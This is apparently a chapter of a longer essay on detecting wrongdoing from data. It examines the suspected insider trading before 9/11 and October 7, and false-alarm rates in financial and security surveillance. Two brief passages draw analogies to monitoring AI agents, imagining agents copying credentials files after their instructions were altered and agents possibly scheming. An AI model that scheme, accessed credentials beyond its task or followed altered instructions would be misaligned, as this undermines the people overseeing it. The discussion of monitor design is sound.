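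In the least settled case, a professional short-seller told his broker on September 10 to sell $300,000 of shares from his children's accounts, saying the market was heading for 3,000. He was presumably referring to the Dow Jones index, which then stood at about 9,600. The sale fell through because he faxed the written confirmation after the markets had closed. Prosecutors later charged him with using confidential FBI information to trade against companies and extort money from them. One prosecutor suggested in court that the short-seller might have known about the attacks in advance, but press reports said the prosecution quickly dropped the allegation.

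But in 2003 the same prosecutor still regarded the man's knowledge as a "question mark", according to the head of the FBI team. The team head did not know whether the Bureau had ever interviewed the man. The FBI had found no link to terrorism, and one agent pointed out that the man was trying to get out of the market, not to set up a position that would profit from an attack. Searching for profits can miss a failed order like his, because it produces no gain.

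Outsiders have had little chance to check these findings. The SEC finished its internal report in May 2002 but refused to release it in 2005. Humes (2010), writing as the SEC's associate general counsel, disclosed it with passages removed to protect internal deliberations, investigative techniques and personal privacy. Its broad conclusion, quoted by the National Security Archive, was that in every case of unusual trading the staff had confirmed that the trades followed a legitimate strategy, either by speaking to those responsible or by reviewing trading records. The "or" means that the SEC did not claim to have questioned everyone.

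Critics of the inquiry also say that the SEC destroyed its underlying files. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Destruction of Records Related to Matters Under Inquiry* (2011) found that until July 2010 the agency's enforcement division had a policy of destroying all documents from preliminary inquiries that never became formal investigations. Between October 1992 and July 2010, 10,468 inquiries closed without becoming formal investigations. The Inspector General found no improper motive for the policy, though several officials could not explain why it existed. It is unclear whether the policy covered the September 11 files. If those files are gone, nobody can recheck the individual explanations against them, but their loss would not be evidence that the explanations were false.

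### The Commission staff's reply

The Commission's staff saw the underlying material while it still existed. They interviewed the officials who led the inquiry and reviewed unpublished reports, spreadsheets, records of interviews with traders and the exchanges' own reports. The FBI gave them copies of documents from its New York and Boston inquiries. The staff found no reason to doubt the government's conclusion. Theirs was an outside review of work already done, so it was better suited to finding a bad explanation than a trade that the original search had missed. The conclusions are the staff's own, and according to the study's preface, the Commissioners had not approved the text.

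The 9/11 Commission staff responded to the worry about missed trades by saying that nobody can trade in the US markets without leaving records that the SEC can obtain. Someone could hide behind an offshore company or a chain of shell companies, but the trade would still be visible. Investigators would then have found a large, well-timed profit that they could not trace to an owner, and the staff reported no such case.

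This is a good argument about the big trades that raised the early suspicions, but it is less convincing for small ones. A person with advance knowledge who bought a few American puts on September 10 would not have stood out, because a newsletter had led dozens of others to buy them that day, and the person could have given the same reason. According to the staff, the SEC and FBI investigated every purchase of puts on the two airlines, but a small trade with a plausible motive would have been the easiest to clear by mistake.

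The staff also addressed a persistent rumour that someone had left profits from the options uncollected, as if afraid to claim them. Profitable options are exercised automatically when they expire unless the customer instructs otherwise. Such an instruction is so unusual that the Options Clearing Corporation, which processes the trades, contacts the broker to check. Its employees remembered no such calls after September 11. In any case, the investigators had searched for people who held profitable positions, whether or not they had cashed them in.

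For foreign markets, the SEC relied on its counterparts in other countries, which investigated at its request and reported no trading based on advance knowledge. The FBI told Greenburg that nearly all the foreign agencies had cooperated well, though the Swiss had been reluctant to share information. The most prominent contrary claim came from Ernst Welteke, president of Germany's central bank, who said soon after the attacks that there had been insider trading in airline and insurance shares and in gold and oil. The bank retracted many of his remarks within days. Germany's securities regulator reported in December that it had found no evidence of illicit trading, and German investigators later told the Commission's staff the same.

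Intelligence gathered after the attacks, including captured documents and interrogations of al-Qaeda members such as the planner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, also gave no sign that the group had traded on its knowledge of the plot. Only its top leaders and the main planners knew the details, and the staff thought it incredible that they would have risked the operation for a profit on shares. This is evidence against al-Qaeda's involvement in the trades, but it does little to rule out that someone else had heard of the plot, a possibility critics have stressed. The final report, as Snopes quotes it, describes the buyer of the United puts as having "no conceivable ties to al Qaeda", but a buyer without such ties could still have heard of the plot. The adviser's purchase of American shares is better evidence because it counts against foreknowledge from any source.

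### The hijackers' own records

One automated monitor, CAPPS, did flag some of the hijackers. Airlines used it to score passengers for possible danger and to pick some at random for extra checks. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes* to its final report, CAPPS selected ten of the 19 hijackers on the morning of the attacks, although it seems to have picked their leader, Mohamed Atta, at random. The procedures that followed were meant for another kind of threat. Even a passenger who could not answer the standard security questions at check-in would only have had his bags searched for explosives.

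The hijackers' banking raised no comparable alarm. About $300,000 passed through their US accounts, which they opened in their own names with passports and other identity documents. They made occasional large deposits and frequent small withdrawals from cash machines, as many other customers did. Some of the money came by wire from Dubai, where an accomplice worked for a computer wholesaler. The largest transfer, $70,000 in September 2000, displeased Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who thought a payment that large would alert the security services. It didn't, and the accomplice hadn't been worried, because computer companies in Dubai often sent such sums.

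Roth, Greenburg and Wille concluded in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* that the banks' controls, which were designed mainly to find drug money and large-scale fraud, could not have detected these transactions. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because nothing obvious about the accounts would have ranked them above those of other customers. The records became useful once the FBI knew whose they were. For example, an exchange house in Dubai had copied the accomplice's work identity card and noted his phone number when he sent the first transfer. Those details helped the FBI identify him and the aliases he used later.

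The only incident that worried a bank came in June 2001, when some of the hijackers tried to cash a $2,180 cheque at a Florida branch of SunTrust. One of them showed identity documents with different addresses, and employees thought the signature didn't match the one on file. The manager refused the cheque and warned other branches to watch the account for fraud. SunTrust did not consider telling the government, because it had no evidence of a crime. No bank filed a suspicious activity report, the form that US banks use to alert the authorities, on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks. Even in hindsight, the Commission's staff found nothing in the accounts, including the refused cheque, that should have led a bank to file one.

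## Statistical studies of the same trades

Economists who studied the airline options could not see who had traded, but they had years of market records, so they could measure how often such trading happens when no disaster follows. The press in September 2001 had mostly guessed at this.

Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, started from doubts about the early reports. Six puts per call on American looked extraordinary to many observers because they believed a typical stock trades about one put for every call. But *Barron's* had pointed out in October 2001 that the heaviest trading in American was not in the cheapest puts closest to expiry, which would have paid an informed buyer the most. An analyst had also advised selling American's shares the week before. And the dealers who sold the puts had not raised their prices, as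 they would have if they had suspected the buyers of knowing something.

### Poteshman's benchmark and measures

Poteshman built his benchmark from daily trading in options on the 1,000 largest companies from January 2, 1990 to September 4, 2001. This gave him about 954,000 daily values for each of his two ratios. He left out trading by dealers. For everyone else, he measured each day's net trading as the change in the number of contracts outstanding since the end of the previous day. He compared the last four trading days before the attacks, September 5, 6, 7 and 10, with this history.

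One of his three measures was the put-call ratio, which divides trading in puts by trading in calls. The ratio counts buying and selling a put in the same way, although a fall in the share price helps the buyer and hurts the seller.

The short-long ratio corrects this. It adds up the trades that gain from a fall (puts bought and calls sold), subtracts those that gain from a rise (calls bought and puts sold), and divides the result by all trading. The ratio ranges from 1, when every trade was a bet on a fall, to −1, when every trade was a bet on a rise.

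Abnormal put buying is the number of standard deviations by which a day's net purchases of puts exceed their daily average. The average and standard deviation both come from an earlier six-month period, and the measure excludes calls.

The table gives the highest value that either airline reached on the four days. A quantile of 0.97 means the value was higher than 97% of those in the benchmark.

| Measure | Highest value | Quantile among single days | Quantile among four-day maxima |
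|---|---|---|---|
| Put-call ratio | 105.42 (United, September 6) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Short-long ratio | 0.89 (American, September 10) | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Abnormal put buying | 3.83 (American, September 10) | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The last column is the fair comparison because Poteshman, like the press, had picked the most extreme of four days. If an ordinary day has a 3% chance of reaching a given value, the chance that at least one of four independent days reaches it is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. A value at the 0.97 quantile of single days should therefore be at about the 0.89 quantile of four-day maxima, as the put-call ratio was. The same calculation turns 0.99 into 0.96. It would turn 0.80 into 0.41, a little below the 0.49 that Poteshman found, presumably because trading on consecutive days is not independent.

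Poteshman also used the higher of the two airlines' values without correcting for that choice. If the airlines were independent, the correction would lower 0.96 to 0.96², or about 0.92, and the chance of seeing such a value in an ordinary period would double from 4% to 8%. Airlines respond to much of the same news, so the right figure is probably between 0.92 and 0.96. Poteshman raised the issue in a footnote but did not build a benchmark for pairs of companies. He reasoned that few events naturally involve two stocks, and that even for September 11 one could just as well include insurers and firms based at the World Trade Center.

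### Which measure to believe

The put-call ratio is the least reliable of the three because it becomes enormous when hardly anyone trades calls. At least a tenth of the four-day periods in the benchmark included a day with trading in puts but none in calls, which makes the ratio infinite. The short-long ratio does not have this problem, and by that measure the days before September 11 were almost exactly average.

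Poteshman gave the most weight to abnormal put buying, because buying puts was the simplest way to trade on knowledge of the attacks, and other people's trades in calls can hide such purchases in a put-call ratio. This is a good reason, but it also favours the only measure that remained above the 0.95 quantile once he compared like with like. He concluded that the trading was "consistent with investors trading on advance knowledge of the attacks".

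That is a weak claim, because the trading was also consistent with other explanations. A year has about 63 periods of four trading days, so a typical large company would reach the 0.96 quantile two or three times a year. Poteshman argued that an extreme value just before important news is reasonable evidence of private information, because any other cause would have to be unusually large. But unusually large surges are fairly common by his own figures, and few of them can have come before anything like September 11.

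He also checked whether market conditions could explain the surge by estimating what levels of abnormal put buying to expect given the total trading in a company's options, recent movements in its shares and the market, and the volume of share trading. On September 10, abnormal put buying in American had to exceed 1.29 to be in the top 5% and 4.27 to be in the top 1%. It was 3.83, which was still unusual but short of the top 1%. These adjustments could not allow for a newsletter telling its readers to buy the puts.

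Poteshman checked the press's reasoning against a later crash. On November 12, 2001, an American Airlines plane crashed in New York. Three trading days earlier, the put-call ratio on American had been 7.74, higher than the 6.09 that the same source recorded on September 10. Anyone applying the same reasoning would have suspected another attack, but investigators all but ruled out terrorism. The case discredits the put-call ratio as a warning sign, but it does not test abnormal put buying, because Poteshman's data on that measure ended on September 20.

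### A search through 9.6 million option prices

*Detecting abnormal trading activities in option markets* (Chesney, Crameri and Mancini, 2015) looked for individual suspicious trades in 9.6 million daily option prices from 1996 to 2009. The prices covered 31 companies, mainly airlines, banks and insurers.

For each day, they found the contract whose open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) had risen most. A rise close to the day's trading volume meant that few of the new contracts had changed hands again, which suggested that the buyer meant to keep them. They considered a trade unusual if a rise this large and this close to volume had occurred on no more than 5% of the previous 500 trading days.

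Chesney and colleagues next looked for hedging, such as buying AIG puts to protect a large holding of shares. They could not see individual portfolios, so they forecast how much trading in the shares to expect without hedging and treated a much larger volume as a sign that the option buyers had hedged.

These two steps use only information available at the time. A stricter version also uses hindsight, requiring that the option's best return over the next ten trading days be in the top 10% and that the estimated gain be in the top 2%.

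Chesney and colleagues call the remaining trades "abnormal" and regard informed traders as a likely source. For puts, though, they warn that they are testing a joint hypothesis. The buyer might have private information, or might be an executive whose salary, shares and career depend on the company and who wants protection against a fall in its share price. Telling the two apart would require knowing who the traders were. Chesney and colleagues also say that their results are not legal proof of wrongdoing.

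They make an exception for September 11 because, they argue, executives would not have known about the attacks. But an executive can worry about a share price without expecting an attack, and American Airlines had just released poor business news. The two explanations also leave out traders who were simply pessimistic about the stock.

The stricter version flagged 37 trades in one part of the data, which covered puts on 14 companies up to April 2006. Fourteen came before earnings news, six before announcements of mergers or acquisitions, and 13 before September 11. Chesney and colleagues could not identify an event for the other four. The 13 trades before September 11 involved American, United, Delta, the Dutch airline KLM, the aircraft maker Boeing and four banks. Chesney and colleagues put the gains at more than $16 million on the airline and Boeing puts and $11 million on the bank puts.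 The first figure includes $5.8 million from Boeing puts bought on September 7, even though their test suggested that the buyer had hedged that position.

More than a third of the flagged trades came before a single event. This clustering is less damning than it looks, because much of it is due to hindsight. Once airline shares had fallen by about 40%, almost any sizeable purchase of airline puts from the previous two weeks would have passed the tests for return and gain.

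The version without hindsight is a better guide to how unusual the trades were, and it flagged American 141 times in about ten years. The paper notes that this is only about 0.1% of the option prices analysed for the company, but it still amounts to roughly one alarm every four weeks. If the method flagged the other 13 companies as often, there would be seven or eight alarms in an average ten trading days. Thirteen alarms is more than that, but companies in the same industry respond to the same news, so their alarms are likely to cluster.

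Chesney and colleagues tried to estimate how many of their discoveries were due to luck. They sorted about 137,000 trades in American options into 1,000 groups by how unusual they were, and estimated that 9.8% of the groups had returns too high to be explained by chance. They read this as about 98 truly abnormal trades, so by their own account some of the 141 alarms were probably false. The comparison is loose because the 98 are actually groups of about 137 trades each.

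They also ran their method on the two weeks before disasters whose timing nobody could have known. They examined companies affected by floods in central Europe, Hurricane Katrina, a volcanic eruption in Iceland, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The method flagged very few trades as suspicious, and after correcting for luck, they attributed all of them to chance.

This test is useful, but the main results contain a counterexample. One of the five trades in American that passed the stricter version took place on August 24, 2005, and the paper matched it to Hurricane Katrina. The disaster test had used ExxonMobil for that storm. If nobody could have traded on advance knowledge of Katrina, the buyer of the American puts was lucky or had some other reason to expect a fall.

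### Matching the statistics to the buyers

Two of the trades that Chesney and colleagues flagged match purchases that the SEC had already traced. The United trade of September 6 was for 2,000 contracts, the same number that the investment adviser bought that day. The American trade of September 10 was in the October puts that the newsletter had recommended, which had a strike price of $30 (the price at which the holder may sell the shares).

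Chesney and colleagues and the SEC's internal report, as quoted on the blog *AA/UA-PUTS* (2025), both give a volume of 1,535 contracts for the American trade. The SEC traced about half of them to people who cited the newsletter or were on its subscriber list. The rest went in small amounts to established, widely scattered accounts, mostly in the United States.

In their search, Chesney and colleagues assumed that a large rise in open interest was a sign of large orders, and they described the buyer as someone possibly waiting for a future event. But in this case many people had placed small orders after reading the same advice. A monitor of AI agents could make a similar mistake if hundreds of agents copied a credentials file on the same day because someone had changed their instructions.

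Poteshman's result also depends on September 10. On the three trading days before it, abnormal put buying in American never rose above 0.65. In United it peaked at 1.45, on the day of the adviser's purchase. Without American's value for September 10, the highest figure for either airline would have been United's 1.45, between the 0.75 and 0.90 quantiles of four-day maxima. Poteshman's paper does not mention the newsletter.

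The economists and the investigators agree that people bought unusually many puts, but they disagree about what that implies. The anomaly was real, but the economists had no direct evidence of motive and relied partly on what happened afterwards. The investigators had the buyers' accounts and explanations, which are much better evidence of why they traded.

The trades flagged by Chesney and colleagues are a better argument for suspicion than the put-call ratios. A newsletter about American Airlines cannot explain the flagged trades in Boeing, Delta or the banks. They also flagged puts on two European reinsurers, Munich Re and Swiss Re, which both faced large claims after the attacks. Chesney and colleagues can also answer the objection that put volume in the airlines had jumped several times in the previous year, because those jumps did not bring large increases in open interest and so their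 method did not select them.

The SEC has not published a full explanation for each of these other trades, so it is reasonable to ask who bought the puts. But the argument does not show that the buyers knew about the attacks in advance. The SEC's search covered these industries too, and the 9/11 Commission staff reported no unexplained trades in any sector. Chesney and colleagues had no data to test whether the puts on reinsurers were hedges.

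The KLM trade, which involved 100 contracts and an estimated gain of $54,000, is particularly weak evidence. Chesney and colleagues said it would support the suspicion of "insider trading in KLM shares before September 11th attacks", and cited an Associated Press report on a Dutch government inquiry. The Commission's staff cite what appears to be the same report, but give its headline as beginning "Suspicion dispelled of". The inquiry had concluded that people with knowledge of the attacks did not cause the fall in KLM's shares.

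### Short selling before October 7, 2023

A similar dispute followed Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. That December, law professors Robert Jackson Jr. (a former SEC commissioner) and Joshua Mitts released a paper, "Trading on Terror?". They concluded that traders who knew about the attack in advance had profited by selling Israeli securities short.

Their most striking evidence concerned a New York-listed fund that tracks an index of Israeli shares. According to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?*, traders sold short an average of 1,581 of the fund's shares a day in September. A CNN story carried by KRDO reported that short sales made up nearly 100% of the fund's off-exchange trading on October 2. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading on terror* (2023), says that similar patterns appeared at times when Hamas was reportedly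 planning a similar attack.

Jackson and Mitts also examined Bank Leumi, Israel's largest bank, and at first estimated that short sellers had made 3.2 billion shekels (about $865 million) on its shares. They had read the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange's prices as shekels, but the exchange quotes prices in agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel. They cut the estimate to 32 million shekels (about $8.6 million), according to Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War*. The mistake did not affect the number of shares sold, and they stood by their other findings. They argued that dealers' routine business was unlikely to explain the short sales, because dealers would soon have bought shares to offset them.

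The exchange's head of trading, Yaniv Pigot, called the paper "inaccurate and divorced from reality". He said that short sellers in Tel Aviv must sign a share-lending agreement with a member of the exchange, which makes them visible to the regulator.

The regulator, the Israel Securities Authority, searched for suspicious trading when the war began and again after seeing the paper, and found none, Globes reported in *ISA*. It said short positions on the Tel Aviv exchange had shrunk on average before the attack. It confirmed a short position in Bank Leumi, opened about three weeks before the war, with a theoretical profit in the tens of millions of shekels. But its findings covered only trading in Israel, not the fund in New York.

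The most relevant criticism of the evidence from New York came from a pseudonymous short seller quoted by Institutional Investor. This critic said the data on short sales were incomplete, and that several funds tracking other countries had nearly the same percentage and dollar value of short sales at that time. If so, the October 2 figure was not specific to Israel, and comparing it with those funds would have shown this.

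Short sellers have a reason to attack Mitts, who advised the US Department of Justice during an investigation of their industry, but this claim can be tested against trading data. A percentage, like a put-call ratio, can also mislead, because one large order can dominate a day's trading in a small fund, and this fund had less than $200 million in assets. Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Yale, nevertheless told CNN that the evidence of informed trading was strong.

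Jackson and Mitts reissued the corrected paper on December 7 and continued to call for a wider investigation, while the Israeli regulator said it was dropping its own, according to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*. Jackson and Mitts admitted that they did not know who had sold Bank Leumi's shares short. None of the published replies identified the sellers of the New York fund or listed their other holdings, the kind of information that had cleared the largest United trades in 2001.

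## Alerts in routine surveillance for insider trading and fraud

The inquiries into trading before September 11 and October 7 began after the attacks. Exchanges, brokers and banks look for misconduct every day, usually with no disaster to prompt them. They have done so long enough to have records of how many alarms they raise, how many remain after review and what the false ones cost.

### From an alarm to a guilty plea

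Insider trading is trading on important information that a company has not yet made public, such as a planned takeover. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does much of the surveillance. FINRA is a private body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision and watches the markets for the exchanges. Each day it looks for news that has moved a company's share price sharply. Its investigators then examine the trades made before the news, much as the SEC did in 2001.

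FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024), an interview with two of its managers, describes how investigators reduce what may be millions of trades to the most suspicious accounts. They then look for links between those traders and people who knew the news early, using company records, social media and data on who lives near whom. An investigation takes about six to eight months. If the trading still looks suspicious, FINRA usually sends a report of 10 to 30 pages to the SEC or law enforcement.

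In *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading*, Braine, one of the managers, recounts a case from start to finish. When the oil company BP announced that it was buying TravelCenters, a chain of truck stops, TravelCenters' share price rose by more than 70%. FINRA opened an investigation and asked both companies for information. A BP manager who had worked on the deal complained to a colleague about how much information FINRA wanted, and told her husband, Tyler Loudon, about the conversation. A week later he confessed to her that he had bought TravelCenters shares using what he had learned from her about the deal. She told her supervisor, BP's lawyers told FINRA, and within days FINRA referred Loudon to the SEC and the FBI. He had bought 46,000 shares and made about $1.76 million, and he pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

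A jump in price after a takeover announcement prompted the inquiry, and takeovers normally produce such jumps. Neither account says that FINRA had singled out Loudon's trades before he confessed. The evidence against him came from his reaction to the inquiry, and he might not have been caught if he had kept quiet.

Asking people to explain themselves can also clear guilty people. FINRA once asked the bank J.P. Morgan about purchases made before a deal the bank was working on. The buyer was the father of Sean Stewart, one of the bank's managing directors. When confronted, Stewart told the bank that his father had made the decision independently. The buyers of the United Airlines puts gave the SEC much the same answer in 2001, and their other trades supported it, but Stewart's answer was false. He then tipped his father about three more deals, and a friend of his father's placed those trades.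 FINRA's inquiry had meanwhile prompted investigations by the SEC and the FBI, and the friend secretly recorded the father for the government. A court convicted Stewart, who served two years in prison.

### How many alarms survive each stage

The table gives counts for successive stages in the United States. The figures for the Nasdaq exchange come from Markets Media's *Nasdaq Watches Insider Trading*, the FINRA figure from Braine, and the SEC figure from an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* (2026).

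| Stage | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts of all kinds that Nasdaq's staff reviewed | 387,260 | 2015 |
| Nasdaq's referrals to FINRA | 689 | 2015 |
| FINRA's insider-trading referrals to the SEC and other authorities | more than 450 | 2023 |
| SEC insider-trading cases | 31 | Fiscal year 2025 |

Nasdaq forwarded one alert in 562, or about 0.18%. Its staff looked at measures such as a share's trading volume compared with what was expected and the balance of buyers and sellers, which change for many innocent reasons. The figures are more than ten years old and also cover misconduct other than insider trading, so they are only a rough guide to how many alerts an exchange discards at the start.

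The 31 SEC cases equal about 7% of FINRA's referrals two years earlier. That is a poor estimate of the share of referrals that were right, and it is probably too low, because the FBI, the Justice Department and foreign regulators also receive referrals, and several referrals can end up in one case. But some SEC cases start from tips that never passed through FINRA.

Even a full investigation often ends without a charge. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 investigations into possible violations of any kind and brought 303 new standalone cases. If those were the only two outcomes, about 22% of its investigations led to a case. The other 78% were not all false alarms, since a regulator may drop a matter when the evidence is thin, the harm is small or its priorities have changed.

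Case counts also depend on staff and politics. The SEC's enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal year 2024 to 348 in fiscal year 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC (2026) reported that 235 of the 348 were standalone cases. King & Spalding counted only seven insider-trading cases in the first half of fiscal year 2026, but the government had shut down for 43 days and the enforcement division had lost 18% of its workforce the year before. Insider-trading cases then surged in the third quarter, according to Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026). This swing is poor evidence that insider trading itself fell and then rose.

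FINRA's referrals to other authorities have not grown with the volume of data it processes. In 2020 it processed an average of 315 billion market events a day and sent 1,781 market-abuse referrals, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. In 2024 it processed 716 billion events a day and sent 1,369 referrals. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives 885 billion events a day and 1,729 referrals for fraud, insider trading and other misconduct. Much of the extra data presumably came from faster automated trading, which doesn't necessarily lead to more crime. Investigators' time also limits the number of referrals. About 65 people work on insider trading and a related offence, trading ahead of a customer's order, and each referral takes months.

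In the United Kingdom, brokers and trading venues do the first search. When their analysts have reasonable grounds for suspicion, the firms must send a suspicious transaction and order report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the markets regulator. The FCA received 3,806 of these reports in 2025, of which 3,124 were about insider dealing, the British term for insider trading. More than 70% of the FCA's market-abuse investigations start from such reports, according to ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*. That makes the reports valuable, but the percentage doesn't measure their precision, because a regulator could open 50 investigations a year, 35 of them from reports, and still take no further action on thousands of other reports.

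Of the 3,124 reports about insider dealing, 2,969 concerned shares, 131 concerned bonds and similar debt, and none concerned currencies. ACA Group, a compliance consultancy, says that firms are under-reporting in the debt and currency markets. The low numbers may therefore reflect limited monitoring of those markets more than a lack of insider dealing in them.

### The market cleanliness statistic

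The FCA also publishes a statistic that does not depend on anyone reporting or prosecuting a trader. Its *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* defines this as the percentage of takeovers in which the share price made a significant abnormal movement before the announcement. Insiders who buy a company's shares shortly before a takeover may push up the price. The statistic measures how often such movements occur across a year's takeovers and does not identify individual suspects. It was 41.1% for 2025, compared with a five-year average of about 34%.

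The 41% figure may include takeovers where no insider traded. Analysts and journalists sometimes guess the next target correctly, and investors buy on the guess. Sometimes the news leaks. Between April 2024 and May 2025, the press reported 42 of 110 deals involving London-listed firms before any official statement, according to City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press*. Whoever leaked a deal may have broken the rules, but people who bought shares after reading about it in a newspaper had no inside information.

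The statistic can also be too low. It counts only price rises in the two days before the news, so it misses insiders who bought a month earlier or bought too few shares to move the price. A husband who bought 46,000 shares might well not have moved it.

The figure varies from year to year because it is based on a small number of takeovers. If each year's figure covers roughly 100 takeovers, a 41% result has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the rise from 37.8% in 2024 to 41.1% in 2025 is well within that. A change of method matters more. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* gives 25% for 2022, but the regulator has since adopted a method that produces systematically higher figures, so the 2022 figure cannot be compared with the later ones.

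The most useful addition to the 41.1% figure would be a benchmark like the one Poteshman built for the airline options. Some shares rise abnormally in any two-day period. If the same test found such rises in, say, 10% of ordinary two-day periods, only the excess over 10% would need explaining, and leaks and good guesses would account for part of that.

The FCA's companion measures show how much the results depend on the definition. In one, abnormal trading volume preceded price-sensitive announcements of all kinds in 154 of 1,898 cases in 2025, or 8.1%. Another covers individual participants, whose trading counts as potentially anomalous if they don't usually trade that security, traded significantly more in the direction of the coming news and made a significant profit. The FCA found that 99.5% of trading took place when no such news was near. It classed 5.5% of the remaining 0.5% as potentially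 anomalous, or about one part in 3,600 of all trading. Like the stricter test that Chesney and colleagues used, this measure relies on hindsight, because nobody knows the profit until the news is out.

A developer could compile a similar figure for AI agents, such as the share of runs in which an agent opens a credentials file that its task doesn't seem to require. A jump after a new model's release would be worth investigating even if nobody could tell in which runs, if any, the agent was scheming.

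### Money laundering and card fraud

Banks' software flags customers' transactions that might be money laundering, and employees decide which ones to report to the authorities. People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of these alerts are false. The origin of this figure is unclear, and consultants and software companies usually present it as an industry estimate without a dataset behind it. In a Reuters commentary, *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018), Joshua Fruth gave higher estimates of the same kind, writing that employees close more than 95% of alerts at the first review and that about 98% never lead to a report.

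Better evidence comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, which surveyed 19 financial institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Together, the institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts (4%). The share of alerts that led to a report was probably lower, since banks also file reports after tips from their own staff. The institute wants lighter reporting rules and so has an interest in showing that the present system is wasteful, but its figure is close to Fruth's.

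A report states only a suspicion, so neither figure measures precision as defined earlier. The surveyed banks said that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly one follow-up for every 625 alerts. This rate understates the reports' usefulness, since police can search the government's database of reports without contacting the bank that filed them. Employees may also close alerts about real cases that they fail to recognise.

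Alerts for card fraud are correct more often. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction*, cite an estimate that one in five transactions that banks declare fraudulent is actually fraudulent. Their method gave the software more information about how each customer normally used the card. On 1.85 million transactions from a large bank, it produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system.

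The yield is better partly because card fraud is fairly common. In a widely used public sample of European card payments from 2013, 492 of 284,807 were fraudulent, or about 0.17%. At that base rate, a monitor that catches 80% of fraud can reach a precision of 20% with a false-positive rate of about 0.55%.

### What false alarms cost

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to decide who had committed fraud. MiDAS compared reports from people claiming unemployment benefits with reports from employers. Where the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. MiDAS created some of the discrepancies itself. For example, it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month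 period, which made it look as if the person had been paid during weeks without work. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

In its first review of these decisions, the agency examined 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud rulings were wrong. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 such cases and put the error rate at 85%. An employee had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those rulings were also wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

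An error rate of 85% means a precision of 15%, which is higher than the yield of money-laundering alerts. The system could have been useful if a clerk had telephoned the people it flagged. The damage came from treating an alarm as a verdict and leaving people to disprove it when they often didn't know about it. Adding an employee helped, though less than one might hope. The employees may have seen little more than the same mismatched records and the software's conclusion, or they may have handled different kinds of cases.

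Checking every alarm takes up people's attention. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks, and interviewed 21. The participants thought that most alarms were false, but the researchers attributed most of these to "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected what it was built to detect but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For instance, an administrator's routine network scan might look like the start of an attack.

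An agent that copies a credentials file because the set-up guide says so is also a benign trigger. A more accurate detector would still flag it, because the credentials were in fact copied. To dismiss the alarm, an analyst has to know what is normal for that project, and finding out takes time. The paper is good evidence of why analysts find alarms tiresome, but the 99% in its title is an impression from a small sample, not a measured rate, so it is weak evidence of how many alarms are false.

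Analysts who dismiss false alarms all day may also dismiss a real one. In 2013 attackers stole about 40 million customers' card details from Target, an American retailer. A US Senate committee's staff concluded in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) that the company appeared to have ignored several automated warnings. Target said its security team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The public record doesn't establish that alarm fatigue was the reason. But the case shows that a monitor's sensitivity is only an upper limit on what the organisation catches, because analysts can dismiss correct alarms.

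### Late and selective labels

To learn which alarms were true, a bank needs labels, records of whether each transaction was fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, explained why labels are harder to get than most research had assumed. Each day, software scores card payments and passes the most suspicious to a small team of investigators, who contact the cardholders and can label those payments quickly. For all the others, the bank waits for customers to notice a strange item on their statements. If nobody complains for long enough, the bank assumes the payment was genuine.

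Suppose that thieves make 100 payments with stolen cards in one week. The monitor flags 60 of them, and investigators confirm all 60 within days. Cardholders report another 35 over the next two months, and nobody ever notices the last 5. At the end of the first week, the monitor seems to have caught every fraud. Two months later, the bank can see that the monitor caught 60 of the 95 known frauds, or 63%, which is close to the true 60%, but the thieves may have changed their methods by then.

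The quick labels are also unrepresentative, because they come only from payments that already looked suspicious. A monitor retrained on those alone would learn to separate fraud from odd-looking genuine payments but would learn little about the frauds it had been missing. Mixing quick and late labels together doesn't solve the problem, because the late ones vastly outnumber the quick ones, so the newest information has little effect. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one model on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older, more complete records, then combined their scores. On more than 75 million real transactions, this produced more accurate alerts than training a single model on all the labels.

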